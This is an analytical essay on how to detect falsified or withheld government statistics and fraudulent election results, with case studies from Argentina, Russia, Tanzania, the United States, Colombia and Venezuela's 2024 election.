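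One response is to use many correlates at once. In *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, Jiang and Wallace (2017) trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to produce a "plausible growth rate". They subtracted this from the reported rate and treated the difference as falsification. To evade this check, an official would have to keep several series consistent with one another. However, the difference also includes the model's errors.

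*Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) uses a simpler measure for cities. It ranks them by night light and by reported output, then subtracts the output rank from the light rank. A city that is 40th for light and 25th for output scores 15, which counts as a sign of overstatement. By this measure, manipulation was lower where social media carried articles with specific output figures, and there was no similar pattern for articles without such figures. Ranks require fewer assumptions about how light relates to output, but a positive score can also come from an economy based on office work, which emits little light for its output.

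### Argentina's inflation, 2007 to 2015

Argentina's false inflation figures are a much clearer case, because the independent source measured the same thing as the official one. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from the websites of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. He reports in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013) that online inflation was close to official inflation, in level and main movements, in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but nearly three times the official rate in Argentina.

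A supermarket's website leaves out rents, haircuts and bus fares, and its customers are not typical. These limits applied in all five countries but caused little error in four of them. Those four comparison countries show how much error to expect from the method, and the threefold gap in the fifth is far too large to be explained by the choice of shop.

A monitor who relied on regime type to judge which inflation figures to trust would have been misled. Venezuela's figure passed the test and Argentina's did not, although Freedom House rated Argentina free throughout those years and did not rate Venezuela free.

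Argentina's low official inflation rate made growth look higher and reduced what the government owed on bonds linked to the price index. In 2011 the government fined private economists who published their own inflation estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in 2013, and the government that took office in December 2015 suspended the index and rebuilt it.

Many Argentines seem to have recognised that the official figures were unreliable. Martinez cites 2016 research by Cavallo and others which found that households interpreted the suspect statistics in a sophisticated way. But a bond contract pays according to the index it names, so a government can profit from a false figure even when nobody believes it. A monitor should therefore look for contracts, pensions and wage agreements that use an official figure.

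### COVID-19 deaths

Researchers can test the official series itself for signs of tampering. *Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data* (Kapoor, Malani and colleagues, 2020) compared each country's daily cases and deaths with their seven-day moving average. Unaltered daily counts fluctuate by chance and because offices close at weekends. Counts from authoritarian governments stayed significantly closer to the average. Since no government has a reason to add noise to its data, the researchers took the smoothness as a sign of manipulation. The death counts from these governments also failed a test of their leading digits, similar to tests used on election results.

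Neither result shows how many deaths a government hid. A health ministry that spreads a backlog evenly over several days will publish a smooth series without hiding any deaths. Someone who fabricates figures and knows the method can add noise to avoid detection.

An independent source can be used to estimate how far an official statistic is off. *Tracking Excess Mortality across Countries* (Karlinsky and Kobak, 2021) gathered data on deaths from all causes in 103 countries and territories, estimated how many people would have died in a normal year, and compared the excess with reported COVID-19 deaths. Many countries' reports were accurate, but Nicaragua, Russia and Uzbekistan substantially underreported their deaths, and Tajikistan underreported by a factor of up to about a hundred.

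These death registers are also official records, but they worked as a check for the same reason that electricity did in Wallace's study. The public was watching the reported COVID-19 toll, and few people were watching total deaths. However, excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were full, and a poor country can miss COVID-19 deaths because it has too few tests. If excess deaths are twice the reported toll, there might be an innocent explanation, but a hundredfold gap is very hard to explain by a lack of tests.

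In *Regime Type and Data Manipulation*, Wigley (2024) tried to distinguish governments that deliberately undercount deaths from those that are unable to count them accurately. He built three indicators of manipulation for nearly all sovereign states and related each one to democracy, controlling for unintended misreporting. More democratic countries showed less manipulation on all three. He then used machine learning to compare features of democracy, and found that the best predictors of deliberate undercounting were the absence of independent opposition parties and of free and fair elections. This is a correlation between countries, so it has the same limits as Martinez's average, but it suggests that a falsified death toll is some evidence that a government has no effective rivals.

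### Tanzania's two sets of figures

The most direct check is to compare published figures with the government's own internal records. Carlitz and McLellan (2020), in *Open Data from Authoritarian Regimes*, compared the local tax revenues that Tanzania released to the public with verified internal figures. The public data appeared to significantly understate how well opposition-run areas had performed. Tanzania published the data while aid donors and international partnerships were encouraging closed governments to be more open. Anyone who used the figures to study which local governments work well would have unknowingly repeated the ruling party's message.

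An error that favours one party suggests manipulation, because poor record-keeping could make both sides' figures wrong but would not obviously favour either. Internal figures are much harder to dismiss than satellite readings, because the government cannot object that they measure something else. But they are rarely available, and a monitor who obtains some has to establish that they are genuine and that nobody selected them to embarrass a rival.

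Tanzania's growth figures have also attracted doubt. The national statistics office reported growth of 7.0 per cent for 2018, while the World Bank estimated 5.2 per cent from data on demand, according to TanzaniaInvest's *Tanzania GDP Growth Slowed to 5.2% in 2018, WB Reveals*. The tax authority's records supported the World Bank's estimate, since they showed lower collection of consumption taxes. The official rate is about 35 per cent above the World Bank's. The match with Martinez's average is a coincidence, and two honest teams using different data can also disagree by this much.

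Questioning such figures inside the country was dangerous. Zitto Kabwe, an opposition member of parliament who had chaired its public accounts committee, challenged the growth numbers in a central bank report. According to the Center for Global Development, police arrested him at home and accused him of sedition and of offences under cybercrime and statistics laws. Kabwe said it was the first time anyone had used the statistics act. Where the law allows such arrests, a monitor should not take a lack of domestic criticism as a sign that the figures are sound.

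## Reading missing, delayed and redefined statistics

Monitors can use night lights, electricity use and online prices to test official figures, but not if a government stops publishing the figures. They can still learn something from the gap, because somebody usually chose when it would begin.

### Why silence can be evidence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller who can prove the quality of his goods will struggle to keep it secret, because buyers reason that he would have told them if it were good.

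The argument also applies to governments. Suppose many governments each know their own score on some measure from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. Each can publish its true score or publish nothing, and each wants the public to think its score is high. If none published, the public would assume 50 for all of them, so every government above 50 would gain by publishing. The public would then assume 25 for the silent ones, and every government above 25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the governments with the lowest scores are silent, and the public is right to assume the worst about them.

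In practice the process stops sooner. If publishing does a government as much harm as losing 10 points, governments scoring below 20 stay silent. Silent governments then average 10, so a government scoring exactly 20 would gain 10 points by publishing, which only just makes up for the harm.

Unravelling also stops early if some governments have no figure to publish. If one government in ten never collected the data, and the public can't tell which, any government with a score below about 24 does better to stay silent and pass for one of them. If half never did, the cut-off rises to about 41. A government with something to hide therefore has a reason to let a survey deteriorate, but surveys also deteriorate for ordinary reasons. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* mentions reports that American officials could not collect almost 20 per cent of the price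 data for July 2025, partly because Congress had not given their agency enough money.

The remaining assumptions can fail too. Few people notice when an obscure table disappears. A government that can easily publish a false score doesn't need to stay silent. Some governments don't want a high score. For example, a poor country might lose cheap loans if it looked richer. An army may keep both good and bad news secret.

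### How much a missing figure should change a monitor's mind

Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the news is bad, for example that inflation has passed 50 per cent. She estimates that this government would stop publishing in 60 per cent of bad cases, and in 5 per cent of good ones because of strikes, lost staff or a change of method. Out of 1,000 such cases, it would stop publishing in 120 of the 200 bad ones and 40 of the 800 good ones. So if the government stops publishing, the chance that the news is bad rises to 120 out of 160, or 75 per cent. If it publishes on time, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, even before she reads the figure.

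The result depends on how much more often the government withholds figures when the news is bad than when it is good. The table keeps the 20 per cent starting point and varies the other two numbers. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Stops publishing if the news is bad | Stops publishing if the news is good | Chance of bad news once publication stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government rarely interrupts a series | 60% | 5% | 75% |
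| A budget cut or new rule is disrupting many series | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| The government keeps most figures secret anyway | 90% | 80% | 22% |

A monitor can estimate these rates from how often the government has interrupted the series before, and from whether it has also stopped publishing similar figures that nobody finds embarrassing. The monitor can also check whether the official explanation would apply whatever the figure was.

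The delay to the American Community Survey, a large annual survey of the population, is a recent test case. The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) reports that on 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce issued an order limiting the methods its statistical agencies could use to protect people's privacy, and that on 4 August the Census Bureau indefinitely delayed new data from the survey. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the bureau had been adding random errors to some published data so that nobody could identify individuals. An agency that loses such a method needs time to find another. The order also came two months before the delay and covered many products, so the delay is weak evidence about what the survey found. This case belongs in the second row of the table. Still,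 the department chose to issue the order, and figures for small places may be permanently lost as a result.

### The Soviet Union, Venezuela and Brazil

The Soviet census of January 1937 counted about 162 million people, although Stalin had claimed 168 million three years earlier. Famine accounted for much of the shortfall. The government suppressed the results and, as the economist Justin Wolfers recounts in his newsletter Platypus Economics, shot the men who ran the census. Census-takers had visited households across the country, so the government clearly had a figure. A second census in 1939 officially counted about 170 million. Its statisticians knew what had happened to their predecessors, which is a good reason to trust the second total less than the first.

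Venezuela's official inflation rate agreed with online prices between 2007 and 2011, but the government stopped publishing it as the economy collapsed under President Nicolás Maduro. A monitor who had found the earlier figures accurate should have taken the missing figures more seriously, because the government had previously been willing to publish high inflation.

In June 2020, President Jair Bolsonaro's government in Brazil delayed its daily COVID-19 figures until after the evening news, then removed the cumulative totals from public view. Neither step required falsifying data. But the states kept their own counts, so newspapers could add them up and publish a national total. When a total disappears, a monitor should first check whether anyone still publishes the figures that make it up.

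The same approach works for some of the statistics Russia has withdrawn. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia stopped publishing detailed customs statistics, and later resumed with much less detail. Its trading partners still record what they buy from Russia and sell to it, so a monitor can rebuild much of the missing data from their figures.

### Redefined figures

A government can also keep a series going but change what it counts. China reported a youth unemployment rate of 21.3 per cent for June 2023, then stopped publishing the series. When the series returned without students, the rate for December was 14.9 per cent. Leaving out students is defensible, because a student who wants a weekend job is not in the same position as a graduate with no work. But the two figures don't show whether youth unemployment fell. To find out, a monitor needs at least one month measured both ways, which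 a statistics office with nothing to hide can usually provide.

*Can Official Russian Statistics Be Trusted?* (Khachaturov, 2025) reports that Russian regional authorities, wanting to show progress after a series of presidential decrees in May 2012, recorded suicides as "injuries of undetermined intent" and deaths from circulatory disease as deaths from old age. By various estimates, about 10 per cent of Russian deaths now have such uninformative codes. The relabelling of suicides is hard to detect from a falling suicide rate alone. A monitor can find it by adding the neighbouring categories together, because a real fall in suicides would not raise deaths of undetermined intent by a similar number.

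Khachaturov lists other signs of distortion, including a sudden change of method, an unexplained jump, a conflict with another source, and the use of the figure to judge officials or distribute money. None of them is proof alone. He also warns against dismissing Russian data altogether, which he calls intellectual laziness. He finds no serious evidence that Russia falsified its wartime growth, which heavy weapons production can explain. Because official series depend on one another, he thinks an invented one would eventually contradict the others. That is probably true of large inventions, but figures that Russia has classified can't be checked this way.

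### The American record in 2025 and 2026

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces America's jobs and inflation figures, published a weak jobs report that also cut 258,000 jobs from its estimates for May and June. President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming the numbers were "rigged" to make him look bad. The Senate had confirmed her with 86 votes for a four-year term that began in January 2024.

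*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration has never presented evidence that the bureau manipulated data. Trump also accused McEntarfer of inflating job numbers before the 2024 election to help his opponent, Kamala Harris, and cited an overstatement of about 818,000 jobs. But the bureau itself had announced the error in August 2024, more than two months before the vote. Officials who wanted to help Harris would have had reason to wait until after the election.

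The Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (2026), published on 18 August without named authors, put the number of noncitizens who voted in 2020 at over 24,000, compared with more than 128 million voters whom it classed as citizens. The analysts linked a commercial list of voters to federal records. They counted a voter as a noncitizen if any record indicated it and no record showed that the person had become a citizen by election day. The count would therefore include naturalised citizens with incomplete papers and citizens whom the analysts had matched to somebody else's immigration record.

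The document has an appendix on its methods, and the analysts used only matches they considered highly reliable, but they gave no error rate. When an event is this rare, even a small rate of false matches could account for the whole total. The 24,000 are about 0.019 per cent of the voters analysed. Justin Levitt, an election lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, told News From The States that false matches at that rate would not be unusual and would reduce the total to zero. Wang, Joffe-Block and Parks (2026) point out in *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* that the analysts found 400 noncitizen voters in Georgia in 2020 alone, whereas an intensive audit by the state's Republican secretary of state had found fewer than a dozen who had ever voted there.

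A Census Bureau employee who asked for anonymity said that career staff had not done the work and that some of the team had ties to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by people from Trump's first administration. The bureau did not respond to questions. The American Statistical Association (2026) called on the bureau to renounce the document. Wolfers called it a lie, but the public evidence shows only that the number is unsupported. It would be falsification only if the people who published it knew it was untrue.

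*When U.S. Data Lies, the World Listens* (Saubestre and Trivedi, 2025) uses the term "data theater" for official-looking numbers that people stage to mislead. A monitor can set motive aside and ask the questions statisticians normally ask about a release, such as who wrote it and how large the errors might be.

The day after the voting document appeared, the Department of Commerce replaced its scientific integrity rules without an announcement. The new rules omit the January 2025 version's promise that nobody would suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* first reported the change. The department oversees the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American economic growth, but not the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

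Wolfers compared the old and new rules in Platypus Economics. The old rules used the phrase "inappropriate influence" ten times, always as something to prevent, and the new rules don't use it. A full-time career official used to oversee the rules, and the department had to publish a yearly account of complaints and investigations. Now the Secretary of Commerce can choose any senior employee for that job, and that person reports to the Deputy Secretary, a political appointee. Agencies that handle their own complaints send that employee confidential reports twice a year.

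The Department of Commerce's order, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), still forbids falsification, including omitting results in a way that misrepresents the research, and it applies to political appointees as well as scientists. Wolfers therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that political suppression has become permissible. He leaves out that complaints against people who work directly for the Secretary or Deputy Secretary go to the department's Inspector General. He does mention a separate federal regulation, the Trust Regulation, that still gives both statistical agencies control over their methods and release dates. An official who suppressed a finished growth figure would therefore probably still break federal rules. But fewer people now have the job of objecting, and the public would no longer see a yearly record of their objections.

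In the model of costly distortion, the rewrite lowers c, the cost of lying, but it does not show that anybody has lied. In another issue of Platypus Economics in September 2026, Wolfers wrote that there was "absolutely no evidence" that the agencies' figures were fake, with the voting document as the one exception. He expects career statisticians to go on doing honest work. That expectation could become outdated if many of them leave, so a monitor should watch for resignations, missed release dates and unexplained changes of method. Saving copies also helps, because the department removed the old rules from its site and Wolfers had to recover them from a public web archive.

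### The charge that growth figures were fake

On 29 October 2026, five days before the midterm elections, the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that the American economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter. Trump's Republicans then lost control of Congress. On 25 November the bureau raised its estimate to 4.3 per cent. The next day Trump called the earlier figure "FAKE" and a "massive, and purposeful, error" and demanded an investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump calls for investigation into ‘fake’ US GDP figures*.

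The Bureau of Economic Analysis released its GDP revision on schedule, although Trump complained that it was three weeks late. The White House budget office had published the release dates in September 2025, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Claims GDP Revision Was 'Three Weeks Late' Despite BEA's Published Schedule* (2026) explains. The first estimate always relies on incomplete data. Later data on software prices and retail sales raised it, and a new survey lowered the healthcare component.

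The revision, at 0.9 percentage points, was larger than usual. IBTimes UK's *Trump Accuses His Own Administration of Releasing 'Fake' Economic Figures* gives the average change between the first and second estimates from 1996 to 2025 as 0.5 points. The Rio Times' *Trump Calls Revised US GDP Data Fake* (2026) cites an analysis by the bureau that found revisions of nearly a point or more at least four times in 25 years. A monitor who treated every revision of that size as proof of fraud would accuse an honest agency about once every six years.

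The motive does not fit either, because a low growth figure before an election hurts the party in power. For the charge to be true, officials would have had to work against their own government and then publish the correction on schedule. Trump offered no evidence of this, and later that day he told reporters that the bureau had made a mistake.

An unfounded charge of falsification can still discredit an indicator. A leader can make one with little effort or risk, because it requires no statistician's cooperation and leaves no false record to find. If enough people believe the charge, they will discount the next bad figure even if it is accurate. The charge also makes it harder to infer bad news from a missing statistic. That inference assumes that a government with good news can prove it by publishing, but an honest government gains little by publishing figures the public no longer believes.

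A monitor should therefore hold the accuser to the same standard of evidence as the accused. The economists who doubted Argentina's inflation rate had collected prices that anybody could compare with it. Anyone making a serious charge should identify the altered record, and the monitor should check whether the accuser accepts the same agency's figures when they are favourable. Howard Lutnick, Trump's own Secretary of Commerce, for example, celebrated the 4.3 per cent figure.

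### Colombia's chief statistician

In September 2026 Colombia's new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, dismissed Ricardo Valencia, who had led the national statistics office for less than a month. In its account of the dismissal, the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria reports that on 31 August Valencia had presented the labour figures for July, the last full month of Gustavo Petro's government. Unemployment was 8.1 per cent, the lowest for any July since 2001. Valencia said that his office had found no anomaly in the calculations, which followed international standards.

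The presidency objected that Valencia had said so before anyone had audited the previous government's figures in depth. It also accused him of ignoring a directive that requires officials to get permission before making public statements, and said that technical independence did not entitle him to take political positions. He replied that the statistics law protects his office's independence at every stage, from collecting data to deciding how to publish them.

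A new government may reasonably want to audit the figures it inherits. But before any audit had found a fault, this one dismissed the official who had vouched for them, while it was campaigning to portray its predecessor as corrupt. Here the figure flattered a rival, so the government has a motive to revise it to look worse. The dismissal is no evidence that the July figure was false or that later ones will be. But Valencia's successor now has reason to fear dismissal for reporting that the old figures are sound. If the office later revises the July rate upwards, a monitor should ask for the survey records and recalculate the rate.

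### What trust in official figures is worth

In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bloom and colleagues used McEntarfer's dismissal to estimate the value of trust in official data. They used an index of the number of newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. It averaged 251 in the week before the dismissal and 378 in the week that began with it.

Other news could have caused much of the rise. The jobs report that day contained unusually large revisions, and a governor of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, resigned the same afternoon. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for the revisions using the index's past response to jobs reports, which reduced the rise to about 118 points. Of the 253 news articles they found from that week that mentioned uncertainty, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or her bureau. Attributing that share of the 118 points to the dismissal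 gives 22 points.

An earlier study had estimated that a 90-point rise lasting a month reduces industrial production by 1.1 per cent. Scaled down to a 22-point rise lasting one week, the reduction is 0.06 per cent. Applied to the whole economy, that is a loss of 19.3 billion dollars, or about 25 dollars for every dollar in the bureau's annual budget of 704 million. Dividing the rise only between the dismissal and the resignation at the Federal Reserve instead gives a loss of 73 billion dollars.

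The estimate is uncertain, as that range shows, and it rests on one event and a small count of articles. Industrial production usually fluctuates more than the economy as a whole, so applying its response to all output may overstate the loss. Firms may only have postponed some of the investment, although Bloom and colleagues argue that firms never return to some abandoned projects. They consider their figure conservative because the public lost only a little of its trust and the bureau's data have many other uses. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and one of its authors, Erica Groshen, is a former head of the bureau. It measures the cost of a dismissal and an accusation at an agency whose figures nobody had shown to be false, not the cost of actual falsification.

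## Telling a real election from a staged one

An election result is easier to check than an official growth rate, because one office calculates growth, whereas a national vote total is the sum of counts from thousands of polling stations, often made in front of the losing side. If somebody changes the total, it should no longer match the local records. But the two will still match if the ruler won by keeping his rivals off the ballot.

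### Why governments that do not mean to lose hold elections

In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011), the political scientist Susan Hyde explains why governments that plan to cheat invite foreign observers. As aid and recognition came to depend on seeming democratic, governments that expected to win fairly invited observers to prove it. Refusing observers then looked like an admission of guilt, so leaders who intended to cheat but wanted to look democratic also invited observers and tried to hide the fraud. Hyde calls these leaders pseudo-democrats. Because they invite observers too, an invitation is very little evidence that an election will be honest, though a refusal is still some evidence that it won't be.

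In *Information Asymmetries and Outside Options on Election Day*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles (2026) explain why a ruler who cheats only if he has to might allow an election he could well lose. If he loses, he can concede or falsely claim victory, and the lie is more likely to succeed if the opposition hesitates. An opposition that doesn't yet know it has won will hesitate, because its leaders risk prison if they challenge a victory that turns out to be genuine.

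Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler values an honest win at 10, a stolen win at 6, holding no election at 4, conceding at 0 and failed fraud at −10, and that he has a 30 per cent chance of winning honestly. If both sides learn the result at the same time and the opposition resists at once, fraud might succeed half the time. Fraud is then worth −2 on average, which is worse than conceding, so he would concede if he lost. That makes the election worth only 3, less than holding none, so he would not hold it. But if he learns the result hours before the opposition and fraud succeeds nine times in ten, the election is worth about 6, and he would hold it and cheat if he lost. Holding the election is then weak evidence that he would have left office after losing.

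A popular ruler has a reason to make the count easy to check. Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, points out that Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's president from 1999 to 2013, introduced voting machines with a paper trail while he had a majority. He could win without fraud but needed to defend his results against false accusations of it. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, inherited the machines and later lost the majority.

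### Turnout and vote share

The simplest fraud is to stuff a ballot box with extra ballots for the ruling party. At a polling station with 1,000 registered voters, where 500 vote and half of them support the ruling party, adding 200 false ballots raises turnout from 50 to 70 per cent and the party's share from 50 to 64 per cent. If a monitor plots each station's turnout against the ruling party's share of the vote there, stuffing will stretch the cloud of points towards the corner where both reach 100 per cent.

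In *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting* (2012), Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues turned this into a statistical model that estimates how much stuffing would produce the observed cloud. They found that systematic stuffing explained the irregularities in recent Russian elections well. The Russian physicist Sergey Shpilkin estimated the number of false votes with a related method. He took the ratio of the leader's votes to everyone else's at stations with ordinary turnout, applied it to stations with high turnout, and counted the leader's surplus there as anomalous. He estimated about 27 million such votes in Russia's 2020 vote on changing the constitution.

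Turnout and support for the ruling party can rise together even in an honest election, for example if villagers vote more often than city people and also like the ruling party more. A monitor should therefore compare stations within one district, where voters are more alike, and be more suspicious if neighbouring stations with similar voters report very different turnouts.

The method also misses other kinds of fraud. If officials at the station with 500 voters move 100 opposition votes to the ruling party, the party's share rises to 70 per cent but turnout stays at 50 per cent. *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) uses a different test to look for pressure on voters. It compares small polling stations with their larger neighbours, because small stations have fewer witnesses and make it easier to identify people who vote against the government.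 If the small stations favour the government more, somebody may have put pressure on their voters. The study found signs of both ballot stuffing and pressure, and concluded that they had decided the result, which gave Turkey an executive presidency. The official margin was under three points, so even a modest bias in the method could reverse that conclusion.

### Round percentages and digit tests

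People who invent numbers tend to choose round ones. *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov, 2014) examined seven Russian federal elections between 2000 and 2012. In every one from 2004 onwards, far more polling stations than expected reported a whole-number percentage for turnout or for the leader's share. These stations were concentrated in particular regions.

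By chance, a percentage falls within 0.05 of a percentage point of a whole number about one time in ten. This happens more often at small stations. A station with 200 registered voters, for example, reports a whole-number turnout whenever an even number of people vote. The researchers therefore simulated honest elections to find out how many whole numbers to expect. A large excess is hard to explain innocently, so it is stronger evidence of fraud than a stretched cloud. But an official who knows about the test can evade it by adding a few votes, so a result without the excess is not necessarily honest.

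Digit tests are much weaker. Benford's law describes many large collections of numbers, in which about 30 per cent begin with 1 and under 5 per cent with 9. Vote counts at polling stations do not follow it, because officials make the stations similar in size. If each station has about 800 voters and a candidate gets between 40 and 60 per cent, nearly all the candidate's counts will begin with 3 or 4. Some researchers look at the second digit instead, which should be 0 about 12 per cent of the time and 9 about 8.5 per cent. Joseph Deckert, Mikhail Myagkov and Peter Ordeshook tried this in 2011 on real and simulated elections. They judged the test about as reliable as tossing a coin, because honest results often failed it and fraudulent ones often passed.

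Kronick describes a fraud that no digit test would catch. Somebody reprograms the voting machines to transfer a proportion of one candidate's votes to another, fixed within each place but varying sensibly between places. The digits of the new totals look natural because the totals are calculated from real ones by simple arithmetic.

Analysts can disagree widely about whether a vote was fair, as they did over Venezuela's August 2004 referendum on removing Chávez. The official result was 59 per cent for keeping him. *Election Forensics and the 2004 Venezuelan Presidential Recall Referendum as a Case* (Carriquiry, 2012) reports that the Organization of American States and the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, called the vote free and transparent, while other groups disputed the result. *Forensic Analysis of the Venezuelan Recall Referendum* (2011) describes one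 peer-reviewed article that rejected the official result on statistical grounds and an earlier study that found no obvious fraud.

Some of the suspicion came from comparing the vote with the petition that had forced the referendum. The correlation between the number of signatures in an area and the vote against Chávez was 0.98 where people voted by machine but only 0.6 where they voted on paper, as if somebody had programmed the machines to follow the signatures. But Kronick points out that the paper stations were smaller and included every embassy, where voters had less chance to sign. When she left out embassies and large stations, the correlations were 0.932 and 0.933.

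In one election, officials in Venezuela chose only 1 per cent of ballot boxes for a hand count, and the choice turned out not to be random. The country later required a hand count of about half the boxes, chosen on the spot.

### Venezuela's announcement of July 2024

Maduro stood for re-election on 28 July 2024 against Edmundo González, a retired diplomat. Shortly after midnight, with 80 per cent of the count complete, the National Electoral Council declared Maduro the winner. Caracas Chronicles' *What are the Chances that Maduro Actually Won?* (2024) gives the council's figures as 5,150,092 votes for Maduro, 4,445,978 for González and 462,704 for the other candidates, out of 10,058,774.

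These numbers add up correctly, but they match the announced percentages too closely. Multiplying the total by 51.2 per cent gives 5,150,092.288, by 44.2 per cent gives 4,445,978.108, and by 4.6 per cent gives 462,703.604. These results round to exactly the three announced counts.

If about 10 million votes are cast, one candidate's count can take about 10 million values. Only 1,001 of those values come from taking a percentage with one decimal place and rounding to the nearest whole vote, so an honest count would match one about once in 10,000 elections. The chance that two candidates' counts would both do so independently is about one in 100 million, and the remaining votes would then almost always match such a percentage too. *Terence Tao, ganador del Nobel de Matemáticas*, in Diario de Los Andes, reports that the mathematician gave the same figure in an interview with El País. People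 noticed the pattern only afterwards, and other patterns would have seemed just as strange, but even with a thousand such patterns, the chance of seeing one would be about one in 100,000.

The newspaper's headline mistakenly gives one in 100 million as the probability that the results were authentic. The figure is the chance that an honest count would produce this pattern. To work out the chance of fraud, a monitor also has to consider what else could have produced the pattern. A careless official who had only the total and the rounded percentages might have multiplied them to fill in the missing counts, in which case the counts would be invented but the percentages could still be true. So the pattern shows almost beyond doubt that nobody got the counts by adding up votes, but it doesn't show who won.

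On 2 August the council published a second bulletin without this pattern. It gave Maduro 6,408,844 of 12,335,883 votes, about 5,800 short of exactly 52.0 per cent. Anyone checking only for round percentages would have found nothing wrong with it.

### The tally sheets

Venezuela's voting system also leaves paper evidence. Each voting machine prints a slip that the voter checks and puts in a ballot box. When voting ends, the machine prints a tally sheet with the votes for each candidate and only then sends its result to the electoral council. Every candidate's witness is entitled to a signed copy of the sheet, and witnesses watch poll workers hand-count the slips from selected boxes.

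In Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the opposition asked its witnesses across the country to collect and scan the tally sheets, and it put the images online. *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), by the election observation group MOE Colombia, analysed the sheets its software could read, which were 73.1 per cent of the total. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) used 81.7 per cent.

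| Source | Tally sheets included | Maduro | González |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral council, 28 July | 80% | 5,150,092 (51.2%) | 4,445,978 (44.2%) |
| Electoral council, 2 August | 96.87% | 6,408,844 (51.95%) | 5,326,104 (43.18%) |
| Opposition's sheets, MOE Colombia | 73.1% | 2,891,553 (30.4%) | 6,392,350 (67.2%) |
| Opposition's sheets, Carter Center | 81.7% | 3,241,461 (30.4%) | 7,156,462 (67.1%) |

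A candidate's total can't fall as officials count more sheets. Yet the council gave González about a million fewer votes from 97 per cent of the sheets than the opposition had already found in 73 per cent. One side's figures must be false, and the sheets the opposition lacked can't explain the difference. The Carter Center calculated that Maduro would still have had less than 48 per cent if every registered voter at the missing stations had voted for him.

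Turnout, by contrast, is almost the same in both sets of figures, at about 60 per cent. The dispute is therefore over who received the votes, and a test for stuffed ballots would not have helped.

The evidence suggests that the opposition didn't forge its tally sheets. The Carter Center examined original copies and found the council's security paper, signatures and digital codes. The photographs online varied in quality, as one would expect from thousands of volunteers using their own phones. Kronick's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on inspecting the opposition's documents. Maduro's witnesses also received copies, and the council holds the handwritten records of the hand counts. If the opposition had lied, thousands of government loyalists could have proved it with one photograph, but nobody had credibly done so by the time she wrote. She adds that poll workers may have opened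 only about 30 per cent of the boxes rather than half, but even that would leave far too many records for a forger to control.

The council's failure to publish results machine by machine is also unusually strong evidence. Kronick counts only three elections, including this one, in which that has happened in the twenty years since the machines arrived. The council blamed a cyberattack, then cancelled three audits, one of which could have confirmed the attack. According to the German broadcaster DW, a United Nations panel that had followed the election said that withholding these results had "no precedent in contemporary democratic elections". Runrun.es' *A dos años del 28J* (2026) reports that they were still unpublished two years later.

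Kronick warned that the council might eventually publish false results for each machine, and that a competent forger could make them pass every statistical test. She advised monitors to ask for the handwritten hand-count records as well, because witnesses from all sides sign them and forging them takes a long time.

Two politicians from Maduro's own movement have since cast doubt on the official result. *Elías Jaua admite que “no se pudieron explicar ni argumentar” los resultados* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Elías Jaua, a former vice-president, admitted in November 2026 that the council could not justify its result. *Exaliado de Maduro reveló detalles de las irregularidades en las elecciones* (Salgado) reports that Juan Barreto, a former mayor of Caracas, claimed to have seen about 42 per cent of the sheets and said that Maduro had lost. These statements add little to the evidence from the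 sheets, because neither man had much reason to protect Maduro after American forces captured him in January 2026, and Barreto had backed another candidate in 2024.

Evidence that a government could falsify votes is weaker still. Euronews' *CIA-Unterlagen* (2026) reports that, according to declassified American intelligence papers, three Venezuelan state bodies could have used pre-programmed machines to shift at least 1.5 million votes in the 2012 election. The papers do not show that anyone did so, and the losing candidate conceded.

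### Parallel counts

A parallel vote count independently estimates the result from the counts at a random sample of polling stations. Observers choose the stations before election day, and somebody at each one reports the figures as soon as officials announce them. If the ruling party's share typically varies by 15 percentage points between stations, an estimate from 1,000 of them will usually be within one point of the true share. If the official result is several points away, either somebody changed the numbers after the stations announced them or the sample was not random.

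A parallel count copies the figures from polling stations, so it includes any stuffed ballots. It also depends on station officials letting observers see the count.

Speed matters as well as accuracy. Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles used the times when Venezuela's tally sheets were printed and when volunteers scanned them to reconstruct what each side knew on election night. Polls closed at 6 p.m. By their estimate, the results reaching the council made Maduro's defeat statistically certain before 7 p.m., and by 8 p.m. there were too few votes left for him to catch up. At about 7.30 p.m. results stopped reaching the council for about two hours. By midnight the opposition had only about a quarter of the sheets, and Maduro could still have won with about 60 per cent of the votes on the rest.

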